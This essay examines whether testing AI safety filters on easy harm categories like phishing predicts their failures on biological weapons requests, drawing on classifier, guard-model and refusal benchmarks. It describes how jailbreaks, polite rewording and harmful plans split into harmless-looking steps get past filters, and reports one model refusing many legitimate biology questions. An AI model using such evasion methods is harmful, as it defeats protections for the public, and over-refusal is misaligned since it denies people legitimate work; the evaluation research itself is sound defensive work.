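Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how a dedicated safeguard can produce such a gap, although the Institute doesn't identify the model in its comparison as one of Anthropic's. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content the developer allows and forbids. In Anthropic's example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write thousands of example requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden. Other programs translate these, reword them and disguise them in the style of known attacks. The classifiers learn from all of these examples.

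The method would work for almost any topic, but each classifier learns to block only what its constitution forbids. Sharma and colleagues wrote theirs to cover weapons, so none of the training examples mark a phishing request as forbidden, even if it is obviously criminal.

In Anthropic's tests of the first version, adding the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, a nearly twentyfold reduction. The topic, the attacks and the main model were the same with and without the classifiers, so this dedicated safeguard accounts for the whole drop. A fraud request to the same system would only have had to get past the model's trained refusal.

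The 2026 version separates the categories slightly differently. The light classifier that screens every conversation uses the main model's internal activity. It draws on the same representations that carry refusals in every category, but it is still a dedicated safeguard because Anthropic trained it to detect one kind of content. It shouldn't flag an exchange about phishing, so it would not pass that exchange to the stronger classifier.

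A developer could train more classifiers to cover fraud, malware and everything else on its list, but each one adds wrongful refusals. Ten classifiers that each matched the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's latest system, but made their mistakes on different queries, would together wrongly refuse about 0.5% of queries, or 5,000 in every million instead of 500. The added classifiers would probably do worse, since many of them would cover topics with more innocent uses than nerve agents. Because a developer can tolerate only a few wrongful refusals, it makes sense to accept them where they help prevent the gravest harms. While developers do so, the easy categories that testers like will tend to have the least protection.

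### One guard model with uneven strength

A safeguard that covers every category may not work equally well in all of them. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. The study extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents and generated more than 100,000 examples across eight areas, including finance, law, social media and cybersecurity.

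The attack tests used the five best guard models and only the harmful examples that all five had caught. They measured how many of these examples each model labelled safe after the examples were attacked. The average share labelled safe ranged from 19.8% for WildGuard to 92.8% for one version of Granite Guardian.

They compared more and less severe categories among the examples based on the EU AI Act. Eight categories cover practices that the Act bans, such as subliminal manipulation, and the rest cover less strictly regulated risks, such as bias in insurance. The guard models resisted attack better on the banned practices, and attacks on WildGuard almost never succeeded in those categories.

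Kang and colleagues suggest that the harm in the graver categories is more clear-cut and that developers train less against attacks on the lesser ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the team tested neither. "Graver" is also a legal distinction here. Subliminal manipulation is very different from nerve agents or child sexual abuse material, and the finding doesn't establish that guard models perform better on those.

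The differences between areas are at least as important for a tester. After attack, a guard model called LLM Guard let through 99.0% of the examples about generating harmful code but only 36.8% of those about cybersecurity, a seemingly related subject. Nvidia's Aegis Defensive showed the opposite pattern, letting through 43.5% of the code examples and 76.8% of the cybersecurity ones. There is no general order of difficulty for testers to look up. Using cybersecurity results to predict failures on harmful code would have underestimated LLM Guard's failure rate and overestimated Aegis Defensive's.

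The order can also change when a developer updates a guard model. Kang and colleagues tested four generations of Meta's LlamaGuard on examples based on Instagram's rules. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model catches more harmful text and flags less harmless text. The score for misinformation rose from 0.045 in the first generation to 0.692 in the fourth, while the score for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third generation to 0.734 in the fourth. Someone who judged the latest update by hate speech would have concluded that the guard model had got slightly worse, although its average score had doubled since the first generation.

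These scores are for examples without attacks, and the guard models are now old. But the unevenness doesn't come from dedicated safeguards, because each guard model applies the same parameters to every topic. A result is more likely to carry over between categories that share a protection, but the protection also has to be about as strong in both.

### Differences between topics and between attacks

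Comparing two categories is fair only if the tester attacks both the same way. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models and measured how much each model's scores varied within a test. In the jailbreak tests, a model's best and worst scores differed by an average of 47.0 points out of 100.

The 47 points measure how much a model's resistance varies between styles of attack, not between categories of harm, because the jailbreak tests are grouped by attack style. Deniz and colleagues conclude that resisting one style offers almost no guarantee of resisting another. Their estimate may be a little high, since it is near the top of its 95% confidence interval of 38.9 to 47.1.

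A separate group of tests, on safety alignment, compares kinds of harm, such as harmful language and misinformation. The standard deviation of a model's scores averaged 5.6 points across kinds of harm and 17.8 across styles of attack. On this evidence, the style of attack affects a model's scores about three times as much as the kind of harm.

The comparison probably understates how much topics matter. Most leading models score above 90 on safety alignment, which leaves little room for topics to differ, whereas their jailbreak scores range from 47.4 to 99.5. The alignment tests are also mostly requests without an elaborate attack. GPT-4o scored 97.5 on them but only 51.4 on the jailbreak tests, so a small gap between topics in ordinary use is weak evidence about what will happen when someone tries to jailbreak the model.

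An individual model's scores can also vary far more between categories than the average does. Grok 3 had an overall alignment score of 94.0, but in one of the tests behind that score it got more than 90 in two categories of harm and less than 70 in three others. Its successor had smaller gaps between categories.

Chance also inflates the gap between a model's best and worst categories. Suppose a model refuses exactly 90% of requests in each of five categories, and a tester sends 50 requests per category. The best and worst categories will still differ by about 10 points on average, or about 13 points with ten categories.

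A tester who uses one category as a stand-in for another risks confusing differences between categories with differences between attack methods. If one team attacks fraud with role-play and another attacks biology with a different method, a 40-point gap between their results could come entirely from the methods. Using every method on both categories takes more work, but without it the tester can't tell whether the category or the method explains the gap.

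### False alarms and false comfort

The same fraud test can correctly estimate, overestimate or underestimate how many biological weapons attacks succeed. Suppose, for example, that 40% of attacks in either category get past trained refusal, and that a dedicated classifier misses 2% of attacks in the category it covers. If the two layers fail independently, 0.8% of attacks in that category get past both.

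| Protection in place | Successful attacks on fraud | Successful attacks on biology | What the fraud test gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal only | 40% | 40% | An accurate warning |
| Refusal and a biology classifier | 40% | 0.8% | A false alarm |
| Refusal and a fraud classifier | 0.8% | 40% | False comfort |

Assuming independence makes little difference to the pattern. Even if every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past trained refusal, only 2% of attacks get past both.

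For models from the largest developers, false alarms are probably the more common mistake. Davies describes a model that looks very robust in its system card, the safety document published with it. Soon after its release, people post its toxic outputs on social media. Both the system card and the posts can be accurate, because the card may concentrate on the narrow set of requests that the company worked hardest to block. The posts are therefore not strong evidence that the model would also help with a pathogen.

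A false alarm can do harm even though it errs on the side of caution. A developer might spend months strengthening a safeguard that already works, or a regulator might delay a useful system. People who have heard several false alarms may also ignore a warning about a real weakness.

Results from an easy category are falsely reassuring only if that category is better protected than the serious one. This can happen if a company adds its own fraud filter to a general model, as a bank might, or if a developer trains heavily on the topics that outside testers are known to use. It can also happen without any dedicated safeguard, as in LLM Guard's results on cybersecurity and code. Serious requests may differ from easy ones in ways that make the same filter less likely to catch them.

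A tester can often guess which safeguard blocked a request from the form of the response. A refusal in the model's own words usually comes from its training, while a fixed notice or an answer that breaks off halfway suggests a classifier. If blocked fraud requests get a polite explanation and blocked biology requests get a fixed notice, the two categories probably have different safeguards, and the tester should not infer one result from the other. These signs are not conclusive, because a developer can make a classifier's notice read like an ordinary refusal.

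Ideally, the tester asks the developer which safety layers cover which categories and gets access to a version with the dedicated biology classifier switched off. The tester can then use fraud requests to find attacks that defeat the model's trained refusal, and try a few of those attacks on biology requests to see whether refusal is about as strong there. The classifier needs a separate test, using the kind of biology requests it was built to block.

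## Serious failures that tests on simple topics miss

Requests about biological weapons can be harder to catch than requests about fraud, even when the same safeguard covers both. "Write a phishing email" names the crime and has few innocent uses. Anyone can see that it is harmful, and one answer provides the whole email. Someone who wants a biological weapon may ask how to keep a bacterial culture alive in storage. That question contains no alarming words, and vaccine makers have good reason to ask it. Perhaps only a specialist would notice a suspicious detail in it, and the answer does no harm until the person combines it with many others.

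Critics of stand-ins argue that testers who stay with simple topics never learn how a filter handles such requests. The evidence is fairly good on wording and expert knowledge, but thin on harm that builds up over many steps, because few tests have covered it.

### A filter that covered one kind of harm

A crude version of the problem appeared in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. Its undocumented safety filter compared each finished picture with 17 forbidden concepts, all of them sexual, and blacked out any picture that came too close to one. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked this out from the code. The code stored the concepts only as lists of numbers, but the researchers identified 15 of them exactly and the other two almost exactly.

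The filter therefore did nothing to stop violence or gore. Three further concepts, all depictions of children, only made it stricter about the same 17 sexual concepts, so it also let through violent pictures of children. A tester who used nudity as a stand-in would have seen the filter block many plain requests, but would not have learned whether it blocked violence.

Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr worked on both this study and the 2025 position paper in favour of sharply defined test problems. The two views are compatible because the gap in Stable Diffusion was in the filter's rules, not in their enforcement, and proper documentation would have exposed it without any attack. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) continued the search for gaps in image generators by inviting a wide range of people to find everyday wording that produced unsafe pictures.

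### Harmful requests in ordinary language

Everyday wording is a problem for text filters too. Karne's monitors did best on bluntly worded requests, which suggests that polite ones would get past them more often. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts put a harmful request in a plausible professional situation and avoided openly harmful words. In one, the user claims to work for a supplier and asks how to access a company's database.

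Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on the public prompts, classifying 91.0% correctly. It classified 33.8% of the new prompts correctly, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. Young reports drops of 6.5 to 45.6 points for eight other guard models.

Some of these drops are misleading because the public set included about 500 harmless prompts, which most of the guard models rarely blocked, while the new set included only 10. Young's published totals allow a rough estimate for harmful prompts alone. On those, Qwen3Guard-8B still falls from about 90% to between 29% and 36%. But Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, which had a reported drop of 26.2 points, caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its detection of harmful prompts may not have dropped at all.

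Qwen3Guard-8B's score may have fallen because the guard model had seen the public prompts during training, because it depends on blunt wording, or for some other reason. Young can't separate the first two explanations, because the new prompts were both unseen and politely worded. Testing new but blunt prompts would have helped to separate them. Young also wrote the new prompts and may have favoured styles that seemed likely to succeed. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

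Under either explanation, a tester who relied on a public set of fraud prompts would get an overly optimistic score. *Intent Laundering* (2026) argues more broadly that safety evaluations don't match how real attackers behave. But Young's new prompts differ from the public ones mainly in their framing, so a tester could fix much of this problem while still using easy topics.

### BioTIER's results

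BioTIER, the graded set of biology questions, gives more direct evidence about a grave category. Marshall and colleagues gave its 542 prompts to 52 models, ten times each, without trying to jailbreak them. Three language models graded most of the responses by vote, counting a response as an answer if it contained the substance of what the prompt asked for. The tested models should have refused 398 of the prompts and answered the other 144.

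Refusal rates on the 398 prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts.

Refusal rates could differ widely between models from the same company. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the dangerous prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute such gaps to Anthropic's practice of giving its strongest protections to its most capable models. Those protections were aimed at weapons, so a fraud test might well have shown little difference between the two models.

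Every model refused the same 10 of the 398 prompts in at least seven of ten attempts. Seven of those 10 concern pathogens or toxins on official control lists, compared with 44% of the whole set. This fits the idea that notorious names trigger refusals and less familiar dangers do not. However, 10 prompts chosen at random would include at least seven of this kind about 9% of the time, so the evidence is weak.

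The results also show how hard it is to refuse dangerous requests without refusing similar legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more of the dangerous prompts than any other model tested, but it also answered the fewest harmless ones, at 76.3%. It usually refused 23 of the 60 harmless prompts that are close to dangerous subjects (38%), but only 10 of the other 84 (12%). SecureBio, the organisation behind the benchmark, describes such refusals in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* as errors of judgement at the edge of risk. That is mostly fair, although Sonnet 4.6 also refused three of the six questions about protein engineering, an ordinary field of research.

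### A theme that most models missed

BioTIER's most serious set includes a theme with 12 prompts, whose name Marshall and colleagues withhold for safety. Of the 52 models, 36 answered all 12 prompts. Even the four models with the highest overall refusal rates each answered between 6 and 10.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Prompts answered in this theme |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 6 of 12 |
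| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 9 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 10 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 10 of 12 |

The theme makes up 3% of the dangerous prompts but accounts for 42% to 45% of those that these four models wrongly answered. The overall score does not show this concentration. A tester who drew 20 of the 398 prompts at random would have a 53% chance of missing the theme entirely.

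The specialists who wrote the prompts may recognize a danger that the models, and the people who trained them, do not detect. Or developers may have considered the subject and decided that it is not dangerous enough to refuse. Outsiders can't judge which explanation is right because the theme's name is withheld. Marshall and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the models may have revealed less than the table suggests.

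Either way, a test on phishing would very likely have missed this gap. These models refused nearly everything else in the most serious set, so even a test on another biology topic would have been misleading.

### Refusals that changed within weeks

Marshall and colleagues tested four of the models again on 2 July 2026 with the same prompts and grading. Three had changed substantially.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Refused on 2 July | Change (points) |
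|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |

SecureBio's summary describes these shifts as happening over three months, but the dates in the paper show that they took less time. The two tests of Claude Opus 4.8 were five weeks apart, and those of the other models were a little over seven weeks apart.

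Gemini's improvement seems to have come from a new filter in the service around the model. In May, none of its refusals came from such a filter, and in July almost all of them did. Its score on harmless prompts barely moved, which suggests that a developer can sometimes block far more dangerous requests without blocking many more harmless ones. If Google's new filter covered only biology, a tester who ran a fraud test in both months would have seen no change.

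### Open models and the Beam report

The models in BioTIER with the highest refusal rates are all closed, so users can reach them only through the developer's service. OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had the highest refusal rate of the open-weight models, at 47.1% of the dangerous prompts. SecureBio argues that strict filters on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive models are free to download. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts in most attempts.

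Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, a newer open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures come from the company's own test. They are averages over every category of harm, so a model could reach 88.9% by refusing nearly all requests for hate speech and fraud but many fewer about biology.

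Beam was not among the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested, so their finding about open-weight models stands for now. Beam's 88.9% is an average over all harms, so comparing it with GPT-oss 120B's 47.1% would let easier categories stand in for a serious one. Beam may be much better at refusing dangerous biology questions, but its average can't show that.

### What most benchmarks leave out

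Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, which provides the best evidence on how far these problems extend beyond biology. They found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for known risks, mostly with fixed prompts, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. They classified the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the counts as indicative.

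The 81% figure shows how few benchmarks could discover a kind of failure that their designers had not imagined. It does not mean that most benchmarks use easy topics. BioTIER would presumably count as a test of known risks too, since its designers listed the dangers in advance and wrote a prompt for each.

The 79% figure is more directly relevant to stand-ins. Two filters that each fail on 5 of 100 requests both score 95%, even if one lets through five insults and the other five weapons protocols. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for how they do it.

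Yu and colleagues also propose multiplying each category's failure rate by how often users make that kind of request. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model that failed to refuse 15.2% of test requests for sexual content and 2.2% of those about self-harm. Sexual content made up 5.93% of real requests in the data they used, and self-harm 0.05%. Multiplying gives about 90 failures per 10,000 real requests for sexual content and about 0.1 for self-harm. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, about 12 per 10,000, which does not follow from its own formula.)

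This is a sensible way to estimate how often users run into a failure, but biological weapons would almost disappear from the results because hardly anyone asks about them. The estimate is useful for serious categories only if the tester also weights each failure by its severity, as the review recommends.

The review also found that 68% of the benchmarks test single exchanges, and that failures over several steps remain largely unexplored. This omission is serious because a filter that judges each message separately may have little chance of detecting a harmful plan spread across several. Suppose an attacker needs answers to ten ordinary-looking questions, and the filter has a 2% chance of blocking each one. If the blocks are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers 82% of the time.

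BioTIER also uses single exchanges, so it doesn't fill this gap. Marshall and colleagues point to a separate benchmark, BioSecBench-Refusal, that comes closer. It gives AI agents 46 research tasks that each conceal a biological hazard and 61 routine ones, and tests whether the agents point out the hazard without refusing legitimate work.

### Whether harder stand-ins answer the critique

Defenders of stand-ins can reasonably reply that a tester who finds phishing requests too simple can write harder ones. They can also point out that poor test prompts sometimes make filters look worse than they are.

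*ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of benchmark prompts that are not clearly harmful. Some existing benchmarks count medical advice or extreme political opinions as harmful, although a developer might reasonably allow them. Others include requests that closely resemble harmless ones. For example, one prompt asks for a program that posts hate speech automatically. Without the word "hate", it is an ordinary programming request, and the answer would be almost as useful to a propagandist. An attack that only rewords such a request looks very powerful, even though it may obtain nothing the developer meant to forbid.

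Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore released 179 requests that they consider useful only for causing harm, covering weapons and malicious code. They report that many attacks that seem very effective on older test sets get much less help with these requests. This supports the view that failures in easy categories often make the danger look greater than it is.

ClearHarm leaves out dual-use requests by design, though legitimate and dangerous purposes are hardest to tell apart in those requests. A language model also suggested the categories and wrote the examples, so dangers that only a specialist would recognise may be missing. The set should reduce false alarms, but a filter could do well on it and still let through the sort of question BioTIER's experts wrote.

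How well harder stand-ins work depends on which feature of serious requests the tester wants to copy. Wording is the easiest to handle. A tester can phrase fraud requests in ordinary office language, much as Young did, to see whether the filter reacts only to blunt wording. A filter that fails this test on fraud will probably also do poorly on polite requests about weapons, unless it has a dedicated safeguard for them.

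Legitimate uses that resemble fraud are also fairly easy to imitate. The tester can pair an email that asks customers for their passwords with one that asks them to confirm an appointment, and check that the filter blocks only the first. This shows whether the filter can make a fine distinction about fraud, but not where the developer has drawn the line in biology or how cautiously. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals suggest that developers may accept many more mistakes in biology.

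A tester could use tax fraud to imitate danger that only an expert can see, because some illegal schemes look like routine bookkeeping to anyone but an accountant. Accountants are easier to hire than weapons specialists, and a leaked answer would do limited harm. However, a filter that recognises a sham transaction may still fail to recognise a dangerous request about pathogens. The reply is weakest here, because BioTIER's missed theme shows that a filter's abilities can fail to carry over even within biology.

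To test for harm spread over many steps, the tester could divide a fraud campaign into separate requests about choosing victims, writing messages and moving money. If the developer uses one monitor to look for suspicious patterns in every kind of conversation, the tester could also learn a good deal from the result about weapons requests split up in the same way. But this is still largely guesswork, because few benchmarks test more than one exchange.

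Making a proxy harder can break NIST's condition that a proxy be no harder to achieve than the real harm. A cleverly disguised fraud request may be harder to get answered than a plain question about pathogens, because the model does not recognise the pathogen question as dangerous. If the filter blocks the disguised fraud request, the tester has learned little about how it handles the graver category.

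Harder stand-ins also lose some of the advantages of using a stand-in. Once a tester has to hire accountants, write matched harmless requests and grade whole conversations, testing the grave category itself may make more sense. BioTIER shows that grading refusals in biology takes fairly few resources once experts have written the prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a direct test in which FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Few testers have the staff or the access to do this often, so stand-ins may be most useful for frequent checks between occasional direct tests.

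## Checking whether a stand-in predicts the serious category

Frequent tests on fraud help a tester judge a filter's protection against biological weapons only if results in the two categories are correlated. A tester who can run even a few direct tests on biological weapons can check this by testing both categories on several systems and comparing the results. But a stand-in that predicts well in this comparison can stop doing so as soon as the developer adds a new safeguard.

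### What the stand-in has to predict

A company choosing between several chatbots needs to rank them by how often they fail on the target category. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the failure rate itself, and an engineer who has just changed a filter needs to know how much the change helped.

A stand-in can rank systems correctly but give a poor estimate of their failure rates in the serious category. Suppose five systems fail on 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10% of fraud attacks and on 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1% of biological weapons attacks. The fraud rates put the systems in the right order, but as estimates of the biological weapons rates they are ten times too high. Dividing by ten would correct the estimates for these five systems, but only further tests would show whether the same ratio holds for others.

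It helps to write down the prediction and the largest acceptable error before seeing any results from the serious category, because with only a few systems it is easy to find some pattern afterwards and call it a success. For example, a tester might predict that the biology failure rate will be within 5 percentage points of three quarters of the fraud failure rate.

### Running the comparison

1. Choose systems that differ in the ways future ones are likely to differ. If the developer may add a dedicated safeguard, include some versions that have one.
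2. Write requests for both categories and keep them from the people who build the safeguards.
3. Attack both categories on every system, with the same attack methods, number of attempts, time limit and standing instructions.
4. Have people check a sample of the grader's decisions in each category and for each attack method.
5. Plot the two failure rates against each other and compare them with the prediction, looking at the largest error as well as the average.
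6. Use the pattern to predict the target rate on systems left out so far, then test those.
7. Repeat the comparison after every change to the safeguards.

Keeping the requests secret matters because a developer who trains on the stand-in will improve the score on it without necessarily improving anything else. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) recommends keeping any set of harmful requests secret and having it cover each stage of the route to harm, in the proportions a real attacker would use.

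Two categories tested with equal effort may not be equally hard to break. The AI Security Institute took ten minutes to break one model in one category and five hours to break it in another. Under a one-hour limit, the model would have failed in the first category and passed in the second. That would be a real difference between the categories, provided the testers spent the full hour on both.

A faulty grader can spoil the comparison even if the attacks are identical. Maple and colleagues excluded one attack, based on deceptive framing, from their results after finding a limitation in their grader. A tester who has to drop an attack from one category should drop it from the other too.

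The last step is the easiest to neglect. Marshall and colleagues saw some models' refusal rates change substantially within weeks, so a comparison made in spring may be out of date by summer.

### An example with eight filter versions

Suppose a developer has six versions of a filter, A to F, that all rely on trained refusal. Two more, G and H, also have a dedicated safeguard for the target category. The table ranks all eight from the highest failure rate to the lowest.

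| Version | Stand-in failures | Target failures | Stand-in rank | Target rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 32% | 26% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 25% | 17% | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 18% | 14% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 12% | 9% | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| F | 8% | 5% | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| G | 35% | 1% | 2 | 8 | 36 |
| H | 28% | 2% | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. When no two systems tie, the formula is

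r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. If the tester ranks only A to F, the two orders are identical, every d is zero and r is 1. With G and H included, the squared differences add up to 62, so

r = 1 − (6 × 62) / (8 × 63) = 0.26.

The stand-in predicts the target rate very well for filters A to F, which lack the dedicated safeguard, but is useless for G and H, which have it. For A to F, multiplying the stand-in rate by 0.75 gives the target rate to within 2 percentage points. The same rule gives 26% for G and 21% for H, when the true rates are 1% and 2%. A plot would make this difference obvious, but a reader who saw only the correlation of 0.26 might conclude that the two categories have little to do with each other.

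Eight systems are also too few for a precise correlation. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the 0.26 is roughly −0.5 to 0.8. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) notes that with five points, even an ordinary correlation of 0.9 has an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.99. By the same approximation, a tester who observed 0.9 would need about 14 systems for the lower end of the interval to reach 0.7.

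The perfect score for A to F is unlikely to be pure chance, because six systems can be ranked in 720 orders and two unrelated rankings would match exactly only once in 720 times. But it doesn't show that the next version will fit the pattern. Successive versions of one filter share much of their design, so six of them provide less evidence than six unrelated systems would.

Errors in the failure rates add to the uncertainty. With 100 independent attempts per version, C and D would come out in the wrong order on the target more than a quarter of the time. One such swap would lower the correlation for A to F from 1 to 0.94. If several strong filters show no failures, the test can't rank them.

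### Why correlation is not enough

A high correlation can hide the same weakness. Suppose the developer had also given G and H a separate fraud classifier, so that they failed on only 5% and 3% of stand-in attacks. The correlation across all eight versions would then be 0.98. But if the biology classifier later broke, the target rate could jump to 30% while the fraud rate stayed the same.

Medical researchers have long faced this problem. Waiting to see whether patients live or die can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, reviewed cases in which surrogates were badly misleading.

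One case concerned irregular heartbeats, a marker associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart problems. The US regulator approved three drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. When a later trial counted deaths among people who had survived a heart attack, 63 patients died on two of the drugs, compared with 26 in the matching placebo group.

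Ross Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) had already proposed a much stricter standard than correlation. Once researchers know how the surrogate changed, learning which treatment a patient received should tell them nothing more about the true outcome. In symbols,

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. For a safety filter, T is failure on the target, S is the result on the stand-in, and Z is the set of safeguards. Versions B and G clearly violate the condition, because they have similar failure rates on the stand-in (32% and 35%) but very different ones on the target (26% and 1%).

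Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) point out that Prentice's criteria are hard to verify and are equivalent to his definition only for outcomes with two possible values. A tester can seldom prove that a stand-in meets the standard, but can show that it doesn't by finding one pair like B and G.

Fleming and DeMets list four ways a surrogate can fail, and all of them have plausible equivalents in filters.

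| Failure in medicine | Possible equivalent in a filter |
|---|---|
| The marker accompanies the disease but doesn't lead to the outcome | The same systems used to do badly on fraud and biology, but retraining on fraud improves only fraud |
| The treatment acts through the marker, but the disease also causes harm in other ways | The filter gets better at spotting blunt wording, while polite questions about pathogens still get through |
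| The treatment works in a way that the marker misses | A new biology classifier blocks weapons requests, and the fraud rate doesn't change |
| The treatment has side effects unrelated to the disease | A new fraud classifier refuses too many honest users, so the developer loosens the biology classifier to compensate |

Fleming and DeMets consider side effects the most plausible explanation for most failures of stand-ins in medicine. For filters, cases like the biology classifier may be more common, because developers have invested so much in dedicated safeguards. Something similar happened in a trial on children with a rare immune disorder, where interferon reduced serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the markers that researchers had planned to rely on. A shorter trial that measured only those markers would have missed that the drug worked.

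A marker can also improve so often that the improvement means little. Fleming and DeMets describe 16 large AIDS trials that measured CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. The count improved significantly in seven of the eight trials where treatment slowed progression to AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where it didn't. Treatment therefore worked in 54% of the trials where the count improved (7 of 13), compared with 50% of all the trials (8 of 16).

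A surrogate that works for one treatment may fail for another. Lower blood pressure seemed to show reliably that low-dose diuretics were working, but Fleming and DeMets warned that it could mislead for a new type of drug. Likewise, a fraud test that has correctly predicted the effect of five rounds of refusal training may fail to predict the effect of adding a classifier for the first time. A tester therefore has to repeat the comparison when the safeguards change, even if the stand-in has a long record of success.

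Fleming and DeMets recommend using surrogates to decide which treatments deserve a full trial, then measuring the real outcome in that trial. A filter developer could do the same by comparing many versions of refusal training on fraud requests and testing only the best few on biology requests. The developer has some advantages over a doctor, because it knows which layer it changed and can often switch that layer off and rerun the test.

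### Injury rates at BP's refineries

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel to examine safety at its five US refineries. The panel's report distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

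Before the explosion, BP had measured process safety mainly by injury rates. These rates had improved, and the panel concluded that the improvement had given BP false confidence that its process safety was acceptable.

The injury figures were a sound measure of personal safety, and BP had really improved it. But training workers to avoid falls does little to stop a corroded pipe from bursting. Similarly, a developer that halves its failure rate on phishing may have made a real improvement without making failures on weapons any less likely.

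BP also had better evidence, including some measures relevant to process safety, but it apparently did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. Texas City had two other fatal incidents in 2004. A good score on a stand-in can make people slow to believe direct evidence, so even one confirmed failure on a weapons request should override a low failure rate on fraud requests.

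The panel did not try to establish what caused the explosion, so its report doesn't show that better measures would have prevented it. By the time the panel reported, BP had begun to monitor several measures of process safety. The panel recommended a fuller set that covered both early warning signs and past failures.

### Judging a stand-in by its similarity to the target

Some testers can't test the serious category at all. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose using the similarity between a safe task and a dangerous one to estimate whether results on the first will predict results on the second. They study uplift, meaning how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm, rather than filters. But researchers who measure uplift face the same problem, since they can't ask volunteers to build a weapon.

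In their example, each task gets 18 scores. Four describe the thinking involved, six the knowledge, four the resources and four the risks. The similarity between two tasks is

S = Σwab / (Σwa × Σwb),

where a and b are the two tasks' scores on each dimension and w is the weight for that dimension. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and estimate how the chance of a good prediction depends on S. A safe task would have to predict results on similar tasks before anyone used it for a more distant one.

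Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this by using a plan for making a harmless protein from mail-order materials as a proxy for a plan to acquire dual-use biological materials. They give the two tasks a similarity of 0.78, which under their model means an 88% chance that the proxy is good enough. They chose the model's parameters for illustration and have not tested the method on data. With the same parameters, a proxy with zero similarity would still have a 68% chance of being good enough, so the 88% is not evidence that this proxy works.

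The formula also needs work. Halving all the weights doubles the similarity score even though the tasks haven't changed, so scores from different studies would be comparable only if the studies used the same scale for their weights.

The standard for "good enough" is also unclear. The main text suggests that the stand-in should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on new tasks, but the appendix requires only a correlation of 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. Across the eight filter versions, the ordinary correlation between stand-in and target is 0.44, or 19% of the variation. The stand-in would therefore pass the appendix's standard even though it gets G and H completely wrong. Both thresholds seem far too low for deciding whether to release a model.

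The biggest gap for filters is that none of the 18 scores records which safeguards cover a task. Two questions about proteins can require almost the same knowledge, but only one may trigger a biology classifier. A version for filters would need to score whether the same layers cover both requests, how obvious the purpose of each request is, how many innocent people ask similar questions, and how many steps the harm takes. These scores could help a tester choose a promising stand-in, but the tester would still need to compare results.

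### When direct tests are rare or belong to someone else

Even a very small direct test can show that a stand-in predicts poorly. Suppose the fraud results for version G lead a tester to expect a 26% failure rate on biology. At that rate, the filter would block all of 20 independent attacks only about once in 400 times. Twenty blocked attacks would be strong evidence against the prediction, though far too few to distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 5%.

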